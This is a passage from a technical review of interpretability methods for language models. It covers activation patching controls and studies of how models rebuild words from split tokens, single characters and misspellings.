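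Noise doesn't always exaggerate effects, since replacement gave more concentrated ones on some arithmetic tasks in another model. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces off-distribution states, meaning activations unlike any the model computes for ordinary text. In the "John and Mary" task, the heads that copy the answer normally give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names kept this pattern, with the names' roles exchanged. Noise split the attention between them, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide this attention recovered 104% of the logit difference after replacement but only 49% after noise. This suggests that noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing a name, though Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative.

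They also found that restoring several layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, so a high score for a block of layers can't be divided among the individual layers.

Zhang and Nanda recommended using the logit difference as the metric and, where possible, replacing tokens instead of adding noise. Later researchers have followed the advice on metrics more consistently than the advice on token replacement. The number-comparison and language-switching studies use logit differences, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on counting letters in words, bases its patching scores on logits instead of probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had fallen out of use, but the language-switching study still used it in 2026, averaging over five random draws. Misspellings and odd splits need no artificial noise, but they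 make it harder to match positions between the two runs.

### Matching positions

A restoration needs a canonical state for every position it overwrites, but if "table" is split into five single characters, one canonical state corresponds to five positions. Yang and colleagues match a canonical token to the span of characters that spell it, which identifies the right region but not where in it to put the restored state. Copying the state into all five positions would produce five copies of "table", a state that no ordinary prompt creates. Every later token also shifts by four positions. This matters in models like GPT-2, which add a position vector to each token's embedding, because a copied state still encodes its old position.

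Restricting the test to pairs of equal length avoids these problems. Garg and Beck patched large pretrained models only on prompts with replaced words or shuffled spelling, since deleted words and inserted sentences change the number of tokens. Their patching results therefore don't cover deletion, one of the two most damaging corruptions in their behavioural tests. Misspellings can also change the token count, and dropping those pairs probably removes many of the misspellings that alter the model's input most.

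Busigin and Pinter match only the state at a split word's last piece to the state for the intact word, so their method works only for words that the vocabulary contains as single tokens. This excludes names and rare words that the tokenizer always splits. Matching one position also doesn't show what the earlier pieces contribute when later tokens attend to them directly. They apply the recovery formula to cosine similarity near the end of the network, so 100% means that an internal state came to match its target as closely as in a successful split, not that the output fully recovered.

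Adding noise keeps the number of tokens unchanged, and Zhang and Nanda accept it as a fallback when tokens can't be aligned. It would defeat the purpose of research on misspellings, because the model would no longer be recovering from a misspelling.

### What the controls rule out

Even a well-measured recovery may have a trivial cause, and recovery may fail because the procedure was faulty. Full restoration, which puts canonical states at all the affected positions, provides a ceiling. When the inputs are the same length, it must recover the next token completely, so a lower score means the patch was done incorrectly. Complete recovery is not guaranteed for longer answers. In the language-switching study, restoring every position of the Latin phrase recovered about 100% from the first layer onwards. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) treats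 a model's results on misspelt prompts as confirmed only if an all-layer patch rescues at least 80% of the failed examples.

An unrelated donor tests whether the content of the restored state matters. The researcher might replace the state for "table" with the state for "window", taken from "The window is made of". If the model still answers "wood", the patch may have worked by removing the damaged state, or by signalling that a normal word was present. If the model switches to "glass", the inserted state carries information specific to the word. The donor must have a different answer, so "chair" would be a poor choice because chairs are often made of wood too. Busigin and Pinter include a control with unrelated words.

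Researchers can also apply the same patch to inputs on which the model never went wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* compares 33 cases in which a model's answer had changed with 33 matched controls. Its follow-up tests of the most promising sites did not establish that restoration was greater in the changed cases. Without the controls, researchers could have mistaken a shift towards the correct answer at those sites for the repair of a specific error.

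A random vector tests whether any disturbance at the site would do. It should have the same norm, or length, as the real donor, since a much longer or shorter vector could fail for that reason alone. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas went further and varied the donor's direction by degrees. Their main experiment copied a state from a step-by-step solution into a prompt that asked for the answer only. For the control, they replaced each donor h with

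h̃ = ‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

where ‖h‖ is the norm of h, ĥ is a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and û is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The norm of h̃ always equals that of h, and α is the cosine similarity between them. At α = 1 the donor is unchanged, and at α = 0 its direction is random.

They ran this on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 randomly chosen questions, using only the roughly 65,000 patches that had already produced the right answer.

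| Cosine similarity to the original donor | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still gave the right answer | 100.0% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

Most of these successes therefore depended on the donor's direction. But about a fifth did not, so the baseline success rate for such a test is well above zero. Labiosa and colleagues found a similar baseline in one model, Qwen2.5-14B, where random patches rescued 20.5% of the failed examples.

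Mehrafarin and colleagues left out unsuccessful patches because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. The starting point is therefore 100% by construction, and we don't know how often random vectors succeed overall, which is the rate to compare with the real donors' 18% to 33%. The control also doesn't apply to the headline figure of 99.5%. That would require counting the questions on which at least one random vector succeeded, and the count could be high with hundreds or thousands of attempts per question.

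A random vector also can't rule out that the donor merely switched the model into writing out its reasoning. Patches that led to a full written solution succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that led to a bare answer. Once the model started writing out steps, it may have solved the problem from scratch without using any solution stored in the donor. Patching in a state from the written solution to a different question would test this, because that state could carry the same tendency to show steps but not the right numbers.

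### Matching the strength of an intervention

Inserting two vectors of equal norm can change the model by very different amounts, because the size of the change depends on the distance between the inserted state and the state it replaces. Suppose both the perturbed state and its canonical replacement have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45. A random vector of length 1 will be almost at right angles to the perturbed state, at a distance of about √2, or 1.41. This control makes a change about three times as large as the restoration, so it might fail because it does more damage rather than because it lacks the right content. A better-matched control would move the perturbed state 0.45 in a random direction.

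Even equal distances don't guarantee equal effects on the output, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the definition of strength matters. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The researchers took pairs of sentences, one requiring "is" and the other "are", and transferred the difference in a fixed group of features from one sentence to the other. Different methods of calculating the weights gave different patches for the same features, and the researchers tested whether those patches had the same effect at equal strength.

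They equalised the strength of the two patches in two ways, scaling the alternative patch either to the same total norm as the reference patch or until it shifted the output distribution by the same KL divergence. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference between the two patches' effects was 0.181 logits after norm matching and 0.021 after KL matching. The reference patch reversed the model's preference between "is" and "are" on 175 inputs. The norm-matched patch failed to do so on 11 of these, while the KL-matched patch had the same outcome as the reference on every input. A researcher could therefore conclude that the two patches behave differently or identically, depending on how strength is measured.

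KL matching has a built-in advantage because it adjusts each patch using the same output the comparison depends on. When Zhang and colleagues left "is" and "are" out of the KL calculation, the difference rose slightly, to 0.029 logits, and two reversals disappeared. Matching the norm separately at each position worked better than KL matching on 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself". It left a difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching and 0.085 for matching the total norm. The reference patch is also only one way of calculating the weights, so agreement with it doesn't show that either patch captures how the model handles grammar.

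Matching can also fail for some inputs, and leaving those out makes the results look better. In one stress test, KL matching succeeded on only 16 of 40 inputs. In another, Zhang and colleagues used other inputs to choose a single scaling factor instead of adjusting each patch individually. The average difference from the reference fell from 0.876 to 0.704 logits, but the difference grew on 216 of the 346 inputs.

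## Restoring the representation of a word split into pieces

Busigin and Pinter tested which parts of a model carry out detokenization, the rebuilding of a word from its pieces. They took English words that Llama 2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole, split them artificially, and swapped activations between splits that the model rebuilds well and splits that it rebuilds badly. In the main experiments, the prompt contained only the beginning-of-text marker and the split word, so no other context could help the model identify the word.

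### Canonicity

The study scores each split by its canonicity, the cosine similarity quoted earlier for the splits of "poor" and "error":

canonicity = cos(h_split(last piece, 30), h_intact(word, 30))

Busigin and Pinter number the layers from 0 to 31, so layer 1, where most of their findings lie, is the second layer, and layer 30 is the second to last. They avoid layer 31 because it reshapes the state to predict the next token. Layer 30 is also where similarity to the intact word best tracks similarity in the model's predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.86 between cosine similarity and KL divergence.

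They also sorted the words into fifths by canonicity and checked how often the model's most probable next token was the same after the split word as after the intact one. It was the same 78% of the time in the top fifth (mean canonicity 0.97) and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth (mean 0.65). Canonicity is therefore a good guide to the model's behaviour, though about a fifth of the best-rebuilt words still lead to a different prediction. A low score may mean that the model has lost the word, but the study leaves open the possibility that the model represents it with a state that points in a different direction from the usual one.

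### Pairs that share a piece

Each pair in the experiment consists of a successful split and a failed one that share a piece and differ in canonicity by at least 0.30. The shared piece comes last in 6,409 pairs, as in "po" plus "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" plus "or" (0.48). It comes first in 6,254 pairs, as in "fo" plus "lder" (0.94) and "fo" plus "od" (0.51).

In the poor–error pair, the second position has the same embedding ("or") in both runs, so its representations can't differ until attention brings in information from "po" or "err". In the folder–food pair, the first position that attention draws on is identical in both runs at every layer, because "fo" comes before the pieces that differ. The difference begins at the second position, with the embeddings of "lder" and "od".

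The successful split is normally the donor. For example, Busigin and Pinter insert one activation from the run on "po", "or" into the run on "err", "or", let the model finish, and measure how similar the state at layer 30 is to the state for the intact word "poor". Similarity to the donor's word averages about 0.43 in failed runs before patching and 0.95 in donor runs. The percentages for patches below are shares of the gap between these two averages.

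### Attention and the MLP at layer 1

When the pair shares its last piece, patching the attention output of layer 1 at the second position closes 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. Patching at layer 0 has no effect, and patching MLP outputs closes at most 28% of the gap, at layer 2.

The same attention patch closes only 1% of the gap when the two splits share their first piece. We would expect this if attention carries information about the first piece, since "fo" is the same in both runs. Inserting the failed run's attention output into the successful run lowers the similarity only from 0.94 to 0.92. This also rules out the idea that attention carries a general signal of success, because swapping attention outputs between a successful and a failed split barely changes either result. Patching the MLP output of layer 1 in these pairs closes 53% of the gap.

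Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first brings a signal from the earlier piece to the last position, and that the MLP then combines that signal with the last piece.

Most of the attention effect comes from three of the layer's 32 heads. Patching head 27 closes 17% of the gap and patching heads 24 and 28 closes 7%, but patching all three closes 39%, well above the 24% sum of the separate effects. The effect comes almost entirely from the value vectors at the first piece. Patching the queries, keys or attention weights changes almost nothing. The attention weights may differ little between the two runs because the input has only three positions.

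The outputs of the three heads only weakly resemble the embedding of the intact word. Their average cosine similarity with it is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This similarity is probably not accidental, since two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Its strength also predicts moderately well which splits succeed (a rank correlation of 0.52).

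The evidence that the MLP combines the pieces is less direct. The inserted MLP output comes from a run that contained "lder", so it could move the state towards "folder" just by carrying information about "lder", even if the MLP had not combined it with "fo". Inserting the MLP output from a run on "ho" plus "lder" could test this. If that output moved the state for "fo" plus "od" just as far towards "folder", the patch would be transferring the second piece and not the whole word.

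A second experiment shows that the MLP matters, but not that it is necessary. Setting its layer 1 output at the second position to zero lowers canonicity in successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78. Zeroing the layer 0 MLP lowers canonicity by a similar amount, while zeroing any one MLP beyond layer 3 leaves it above 0.93.

### A transplanted word

Busigin and Pinter repeated the two main patches to check whether they change what the model predicts. They counted how often the most probable next token matched the canonical prediction. As a control, they took the same activation from an unrelated word, such as "ta" plus "ble".

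| Run | Attention patch (last piece in common) | MLP patch (first piece in common) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed split, no patch | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Failed split, patch from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Failed split, patch from its successful partner | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Successful split, no patch | 60.4% | 64.0% |

The attention patch closes 42% of the gap in agreement, compared with 1% for a patch from the unrelated donor. For the MLP patch, the figures are 40% and 2%. Other measures of the predictions move in the same direction. For example, the attention patch closes 60% of the gap in KL divergence.

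In this table, the canonical prediction is the one for the donor's word, so the patched run on "err", "or" agrees if it produces the token that the model predicts after "poor". This is why agreement starts at only 3.5%, compared with 24% agreement with a word's own canonical prediction even among the worst-rebuilt fifth of words.

The experiment is therefore an interchange intervention that transplants one word into another word's input. It does not restore "error" to a run that had lost it. A restoration test would take the donor state from the run on the intact word "error" and check whether the predictions for "error" return.

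The transplant shows that a single attention output carries enough information about the first piece to push later layers towards a different word. It doesn't explain why "err" plus "or" fails. Attention might deliver too weak a signal from "err", or the MLP might respond badly to that signal combined with "or". Replacing the signal from "err" with the one from "po" avoids both problems because it gives the model a combination it already handles well.

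The unrelated donor is also a weak control. It shows that an arbitrary disturbance at this site doesn't produce the predictions for "poor", but there was no particular reason to expect a signal from "ta" to produce them.

### Why one patch closes only half the gap

Suppose a researcher replaces the entire residual stream at the second position after layer 1 in the poor–error pair. The patched run then differs from the donor run only at the first position, which still holds "err". The rest of the effect must therefore reach the second position through attention in later layers.

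Busigin and Pinter also ran this patch, and it closes 60.5% of the gap. The same patch after layer 2 closes at least 80%. Layer 1 attention therefore makes the largest single contribution, but roughly 40% of the gap depends on information the second position receives from the first after layer 1. About half of that, or more, depends on what it receives at layer 2.

In the folder–food pair, the first position already matches, so replacing the whole residual stream at the second position would close the entire gap at any layer. The 47% of the gap that remains after the MLP patch must come from the rest of the state at that position, which still includes the embedding of "od" and what layer 0 computed from it. Later layers still read both.

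These shares cannot be added together to divide the effect among parts of the model, because the two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs and the three attention heads have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A large behavioural gap also remains, since nearly three quarters of the patched runs still fail to give the donor word's top prediction.

### Longer words

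Busigin and Pinter also split words into up to six pieces, using pairs such as "ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" and "part", "ic", "ipa", "tion", which differ only in the first piece. They replaced the residual stream at the last piece after each layer in turn and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six, so the third piece adds about three layers and each further piece adds less than one.

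The layer at which the patch reaches 80% depends on distance as well as length. In 4,609 pairs of three-piece words that differ only in the middle piece, the patch reaches 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

A disruption test suggests why extra pieces do so little harm. The researchers took successful splits and replaced the states at the middle pieces with those from the failed partner. The tokens there are identical in the two runs, so the replacement can only remove information those positions had picked up from the first piece. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each successive position, as it would if information passed from piece to piece along the word.

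Disrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In five-piece words, the drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from disrupting each position separately. The positions are therefore partly redundant, like the OR components in the earlier circuits. Most of the canonicity still remained, probably because information can also pass directly from the first piece to the last.

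Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found that a model forms partial words before complete ones. They took the internal states at a word's pieces and inserted them into a prompt that leads the model to repeat what they represent. For "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la", the state at "ay" produced "Lay" in the first layer, and the state at "la" produced "Layla" by the fifth. They saw the same gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati.

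### Twelve models

Both stages appear in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but the depth varies widely with how a model represents the order of tokens. Models with rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotate their queries and keys so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens. Models with learned absolute positions add a separate vector for each position in the text. Models with ALiBi lower attention in proportion to distance. In the table, the patch replaces the residual stream at the last piece.

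| Model | Position method | Layers | Gap closed after layer 1 (two pieces) | First layer to close 80%, two pieces | First layer to close 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | RoPE | 24 | 74.0% | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 62.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Llama 2-7B | RoPE | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B | RoPE | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RoPE | 26 | 51.9% | 2 | 5 |
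| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 17 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 17 |

The proposed explanation is that a RoPE head can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first compute which token that is. Busigin and Pinter describe this as untested. None of model size, depth, tokenizer or training data separates the two groups, which strengthens the case for position encoding. But these are finished models that differ in many ways at once, so training one model twice with only the position method changed would be a cleaner test.

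In some designs, the two stages also can't happen in the same layer. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP work in parallel from the same input, so the first MLP receives information only from the current token, as *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) points out. A signal that attention brings in can't reach an MLP until the next layer.

The early state also predicts whether a split will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the most and least successful fifths of two-piece splits in Llama 2-7B, averaged the layer 2 states within each group, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. Given one successful and one failed split, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words inside Wikipedia sentences. Leaving out the middle three fifths makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

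Later models also seem to recover whole words. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, split 500 words in two, such as "air" plus "port", and placed each in a fixed prompt that continued with an unrelated sentence. They derived a vector for the word from the model's states in that sentence and looked for the closest match among vectors for the 500 intact words. The closest match was the right word in 98.0–99.8% of cases across five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors based on the pieces alone. This shows that information about the whole word reaches later positions, but not which layers or components combine the pieces.

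The twelve-model comparison uses only English words. Ghosh and Jyothi found large differences between languages in how well models handle unusual splits, so the depths in the table may not apply to other languages.

### Earlier accounts of detokenization

*From Tokens to Words* had already proposed this division between attention and MLPs, in which attention gathers the pieces of a word and MLP blocks then retrieve the word. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) had identified attention heads in the lower layers that pass information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones, and ranked them among the most important heads in their layers.

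However, that earlier study places the process later in the network. It compared the state at a split word's last piece with the model's input embeddings and checked whether the original word's embedding was the closest. In Llama 2-7B, this worked well from about layer 8 and peaked around layer 15, where it succeeded for more than 80% of words. The patching results show that most of the necessary information is in place by layer 2.

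The two findings are compatible because a state can contain enough information to determine a word several layers before it resembles that word's embedding. Later layers can do the remaining conversion the same way for every word, in which case a patch between two words wouldn't reveal it.

*From Tokens to Words* also covers words that the tokenizer always splits, for which canonicity can't be scored. The study inserted the state from such a word's last piece into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. Llama 2-7B repeated 64% of the words at the best layers, but it failed to repeat 22.6% at any layer. Conclusions from artificially split words may therefore not apply to many rare words and names.

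In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from each hidden state in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. The probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers at the last piece of a word or name, but not at other tokens. The researchers interpreted this "erasure" as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

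They then used the drop to search Wikipedia text for sequences the model treats as units. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they found were multi-token words or names, but the method missed nearly all the multi-token words in the text. A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is gone.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, ran no text through a model for their main analysis. They split the formula for attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into separate terms for tokens and positions. The term that matches one token with another, for a current token i and an earlier token j, is

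e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

where e_i and e_j are the token embeddings, W is a matrix of learned weights for one head, and the σ terms come from normalisation. With "iens" as the current token, head 7 gives its highest score to "sap", which makes "sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", which makes "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, high scores in this head tend to go to pairs that are common in real text. Other terms favour nearby tokens, so the head is drawn to pieces that are both related and close.

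This explains how a head can attend to the right piece, which Busigin and Pinter's three-position inputs barely test. But it covers only attention in one layer, and in the larger GPT-2 models the first two layers together close only 2.3% of the gap. It also complicates the proposed explanation for slow detokenization in models with learned positions, because GPT-2's first layer already favours nearby tokens. That general preference may still be too imprecise to pick out the token immediately before, however.

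### Stored words or continuous composition

The sharpest disagreement concerns the MLP. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the view that an MLP block works like a memory. Leaving out bias terms, its output for an input x is

MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, with m_i = f(x · k_i)

Each key k_i responds to some pattern in the input, each value v_i is what the block adds when that pattern appears, and f is a simple non-linear function. *From Tokens to Words* applies this idea to words, so that "un", "h" and "appiness" would together retrieve a stored representation of "unhappiness".

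Busigin and Pinter argue from a scaling experiment that the layer 1 MLP composes the word continuously and does not look it up. They multiplied the MLP's output at the second piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined, with no threshold or step.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If r is the residual stream before the MLP adds its output m, the scaled state is r + αm, which changes smoothly with α however the model computed m. Even a perfect lookup table would pass this test, because the scaling happens after the lookup. A more direct test would change the MLP's input in small steps, for instance by shifting the attention signal from "err" towards "po", and check whether the output switches abruptly from one word to another.

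The criticized view also makes a weaker claim than discrete retrieval. In the formula above, the coefficients m_i can take any non-negative value, so several memories can contribute in different amounts. *From Tokens to Words* likewise describes a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors, and contrasts it with a key-value dictionary.

That study's evidence for retrieval comes from cancelling MLP outputs that resembled the intact word, in about 5% of layers for each word. The share of split words that the researchers could decode fell from 85% to 18%, while cancelling random MLP outputs had little effect. Some of this drop is expected, because they used the same decoding method to select the outputs and score the result. They avoided this problem in a second test by splitting country names and asking the model for the capital. Cancelling the selected outputs reduced accuracy from 88% to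 41%, while random cancellations reduced it to 74%. The model therefore relies on those outputs, but the result doesn't show whether it retrieved them whole or computed them from the pieces. Yang and colleagues have since tested removal on character-level input.

It seems the model must store the meanings of split words in some form. As Feucht and colleagues point out, nothing about "pat" and "rolling" reveals the meaning of "patrolling", so the model must have learned that combination in training. The weights of a smooth function can store this knowledge, just as a table can.

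Models may also differ in how much they memorise. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran the two pieces of each of 3,432 words separately through six models, added the resulting vectors, and tested whether one rotation could map the sums onto the vectors for the intact words. The rotation worked well across the layers of Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. For Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked only moderately at the embeddings and hardly at all in later layers, unless the model processed both pieces together. They suggest that the Llama models may rely more on memorised combinations. But when a model processes the pieces together, the state at the second piece may already contain the rebuilt word, so a good match then doesn't show how the model built it.

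## Removing the recovered word or blocking its formation

Yang and colleagues gave a model words spelt out in single characters and either removed its recovered representation of the word or stopped that representation from forming. They then measured how much accuracy the model lost. This reverses a restoration test, which adds a word's representation to a run that lacks it. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the recovered representations contribute to the model's answers.

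### The recovery score

Yang and colleagues compare the activation at each character's position with the model's input embeddings and keep the five tokens that match best. The recovery score at layer l is the share of canonical tokens that appear in at least one of these lists:

R(l) = (1/|T|) Σ 1[t is in the top five at some position]

where T is the set of canonical tokens in the text, the sum runs over the tokens t in T, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

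Under this definition, a token counts even if it appears far from its own letters. That could inflate the score in models that use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, because comparing an activation with the input embeddings then nearly reads off the model's next-token prediction. For example, after "the capital of", a model might predict "France" before reading any of its letters. Yang and colleagues also computed a stricter score that counts a token only at the positions of its own characters, which was slightly lower but followed the same pattern across layers. Varying the length of the lists from 1 to 20 tokens changed the scores but hardly affected where recovery began or levelled off.

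Recovery levels off early in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.2-3B it happens in two stages, with about a quarter of the words recovered in the early layers and many more later.

In tests on additional models, larger Qwen models recover more words than smaller ones, and the larger Gemma model recovers more words early and handles single characters better. But models from different families can have similar recovery curves and still differ greatly in how much accuracy they keep, so recovery can't be the only thing that determines robustness.

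### Subtracting a word from its characters

To test whether the recovered words matter, Yang and colleagues take each canonical token's output embedding w, the vector that the model uses to compute the token's logit. At the positions of the token's characters, they replace the activation h with

h − (h · w) w

Yang and colleagues repeat the subtraction at every layer from a chosen one onwards, which keeps later layers from restoring the word. Accuracy drops when the subtraction starts in an early layer but changes little when it starts in a late one. They take this as causal evidence that models need the recovered words to handle character-level input.

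The effect is probably weak in late layers because later positions have already read the word by then, which is also why restoring a word's state stops working in late layers. Other components may also compensate for the loss. The weak effect therefore doesn't mean that the word has no influence on the output.

The strong effect of early removal is harder to attribute to specific layers. A subtraction that starts at layer 2 continues through the later layers, so the damage could arise at any of them. The difference in effect between starting at layer 2 and starting at layer 10 measures how much subtraction in layers 2 to 9 adds to subtraction in all the later layers. Subtracting the word in only a few consecutive layers would show more precisely where the model uses it, although the model might then rebuild the word in later layers.

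This matters most for Llama, where removing words from the early layers does large damage even though the score detects only about a quarter of them at that depth. One possible explanation is that the subtraction continues into the later layers and removes the words that Llama recovers in its second stage. The score may also miss words that are already partly present, since a word in sixth place on the list counts as unrecovered even if the activation has a large component along its direction. Or the subtraction may damage something other than the words. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could subtract only the words the score detects at the starting layer, then only those it misses. If removing the missed words did as much damage, the score would be a poor guide to what the model relies on.

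### Whether the subtraction removes the right thing

The recovery score uses input embeddings, but the subtraction uses output embeddings. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B use one matrix for both, while Qwen2.5-7B has two separate matrices. In models with separate matrices, a token's two vectors can be almost unrelated. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found an average cosine similarity between the two vectors of 0.012 in one version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B.

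If Qwen's vectors are similarly unrelated, the subtraction leaves the word about as easy to decode as before. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, removing the output direction changes the component along the input direction by c times the amount removed, or about 1% of that amount at the OLMo value. A drop in Qwen's accuracy would then show that the output directions matter at the character positions, but not that the model uses the words that the recovery score detects. Computing the score again after the subtraction would show whether those words can still be decoded.

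Before computing the logits, the model normalises the final activation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes. The direction that raises a token's logit is therefore the token's output embedding with each coordinate multiplied by the same weight, rather than the output embedding itself.

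The shared matrices in Gemma and Llama avoid the mismatch between input and output, but they make the removal less specific because different tokens' embeddings overlap more in these two models than in Qwen. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens in many models and reported each model's mean plus two standard deviations, which is towards the upper end of its similarities. If two words have similarity c, completely removing the first also removes a fraction c² of the second's component along its own direction.

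| Model | Input and output embeddings | Overlap between tokens (mean plus two standard deviations) | Share of the second word removed at that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Shared | 0.398 | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Shared | 0.294 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separate | 0.075 | 0.6% |

Most pairs overlap less than this. But Guha also finds that the average similarity between tokens is typically well above zero in models with such high values, so the token embeddings in those models share a component. Subtracting any word's embedding removes some of that component, which could impair the model generally.

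The length of the embedding causes another problem. The formula removes the whole component along w only if w has length 1. Otherwise, the component that remains is

(h · w)(1 − ‖w‖²)

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, report median input-embedding lengths from 0.81 to 1.60 in four recent open models, none of them used in the word recovery study. A vector of length 0.81 would leave 34% of the component, and repeating the subtraction at the next two layers would reduce that to 4%. A vector of length 1.60 would reverse the component and make it 1.56 times as large. Repeating this over ten layers would make it about 85 times as large, not counting what the layers themselves add.

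For any embedding longer than √2, starting early would therefore do more damage than starting late simply because the error has more layers in which to grow. Yang and colleagues attribute this same pattern to word recovery. The problem disappears if their code first rescales each embedding to length 1.

A good control would subtract the direction of an unrelated word, such as subtracting "window" from the activations at the characters of "table". A random direction would be too easy a comparison, because it would be almost at right angles to the activation and subtracting it would change almost nothing. The subtraction of the unrelated word would also need to match that of the recovered word in strength. The appendix to the word recovery study checks for general damage, but only for the other intervention, which blocks attention.

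### Blocking attention within a word

To prevent the word from forming, Yang and colleagues stop the characters of each canonical token from attending to one another. They set the attention scores between these characters to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero, and leave all other scores unchanged. They call the blocked links in-group attention.

The mask blocks every route between the word's characters within a layer. The characters occupy consecutive positions and information moves only forwards, so information can get from "F" to "e" in "France" only through positions inside the word. If the mask covers all layers, the state at "e" can contain "France" only if the model predicts the word from the preceding text and the single letter "e". Positions after the word can still attend to each letter separately, and the model may assemble the word at those positions.

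Blocking these links from an early layer onwards greatly reduces accuracy on all four datasets, while blocking them from a later layer onwards does much less harm. Blocking them in only the first five layers also lowers the recovery scores across all layers, for every model and dataset, even though the characters can exchange information again from the sixth layer on. The timing fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that attention brings in the earlier piece of a split word in the first few layers.

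The mask doesn't depend on embeddings, so neither their length nor the difference between input and output vectors can explain its effect. But it is less selective, because it blocks all information passed between characters. As written, it also blocks each character's attention to itself, which plays no part in combining letters.

Yang and colleagues checked for general damage with the character-level question "What is the capital of France?", applying the mask only to the letters of "France". The mask lowered the probability of "Paris" from 99.98% to 18%. The next most likely answers were "Rome" at 17%, "Berlin" at 12% and "Madrid" at 7%. The model still favored city names but had mostly lost the information about which country the question named. We would expect this result if the mask had removed the word and left the rest of the question intact.

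The example is persuasive, but it is a single prompt. A control for the accuracy results could block the same number of links between neighbouring characters on either side of a word boundary. If accuracy fell far less, the original drop would come from splitting up words rather than from cutting so many short-range links.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Misspelt words differ from split words because the text itself is wrong. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that handle misspellings and then switched them off. The models had to name a word from its dictionary definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word or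 words, changing one word per definition in the main experiments.

"Young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". To separate the misspelling from the change in tokens, Tsuji and colleagues made a third version of each definition, with correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelt one, such as "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron n (one of the coefficients m in the MLP formula given earlier) by

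Δ(n) = s_typo(n) − max(s_clean(n), s_split(n))

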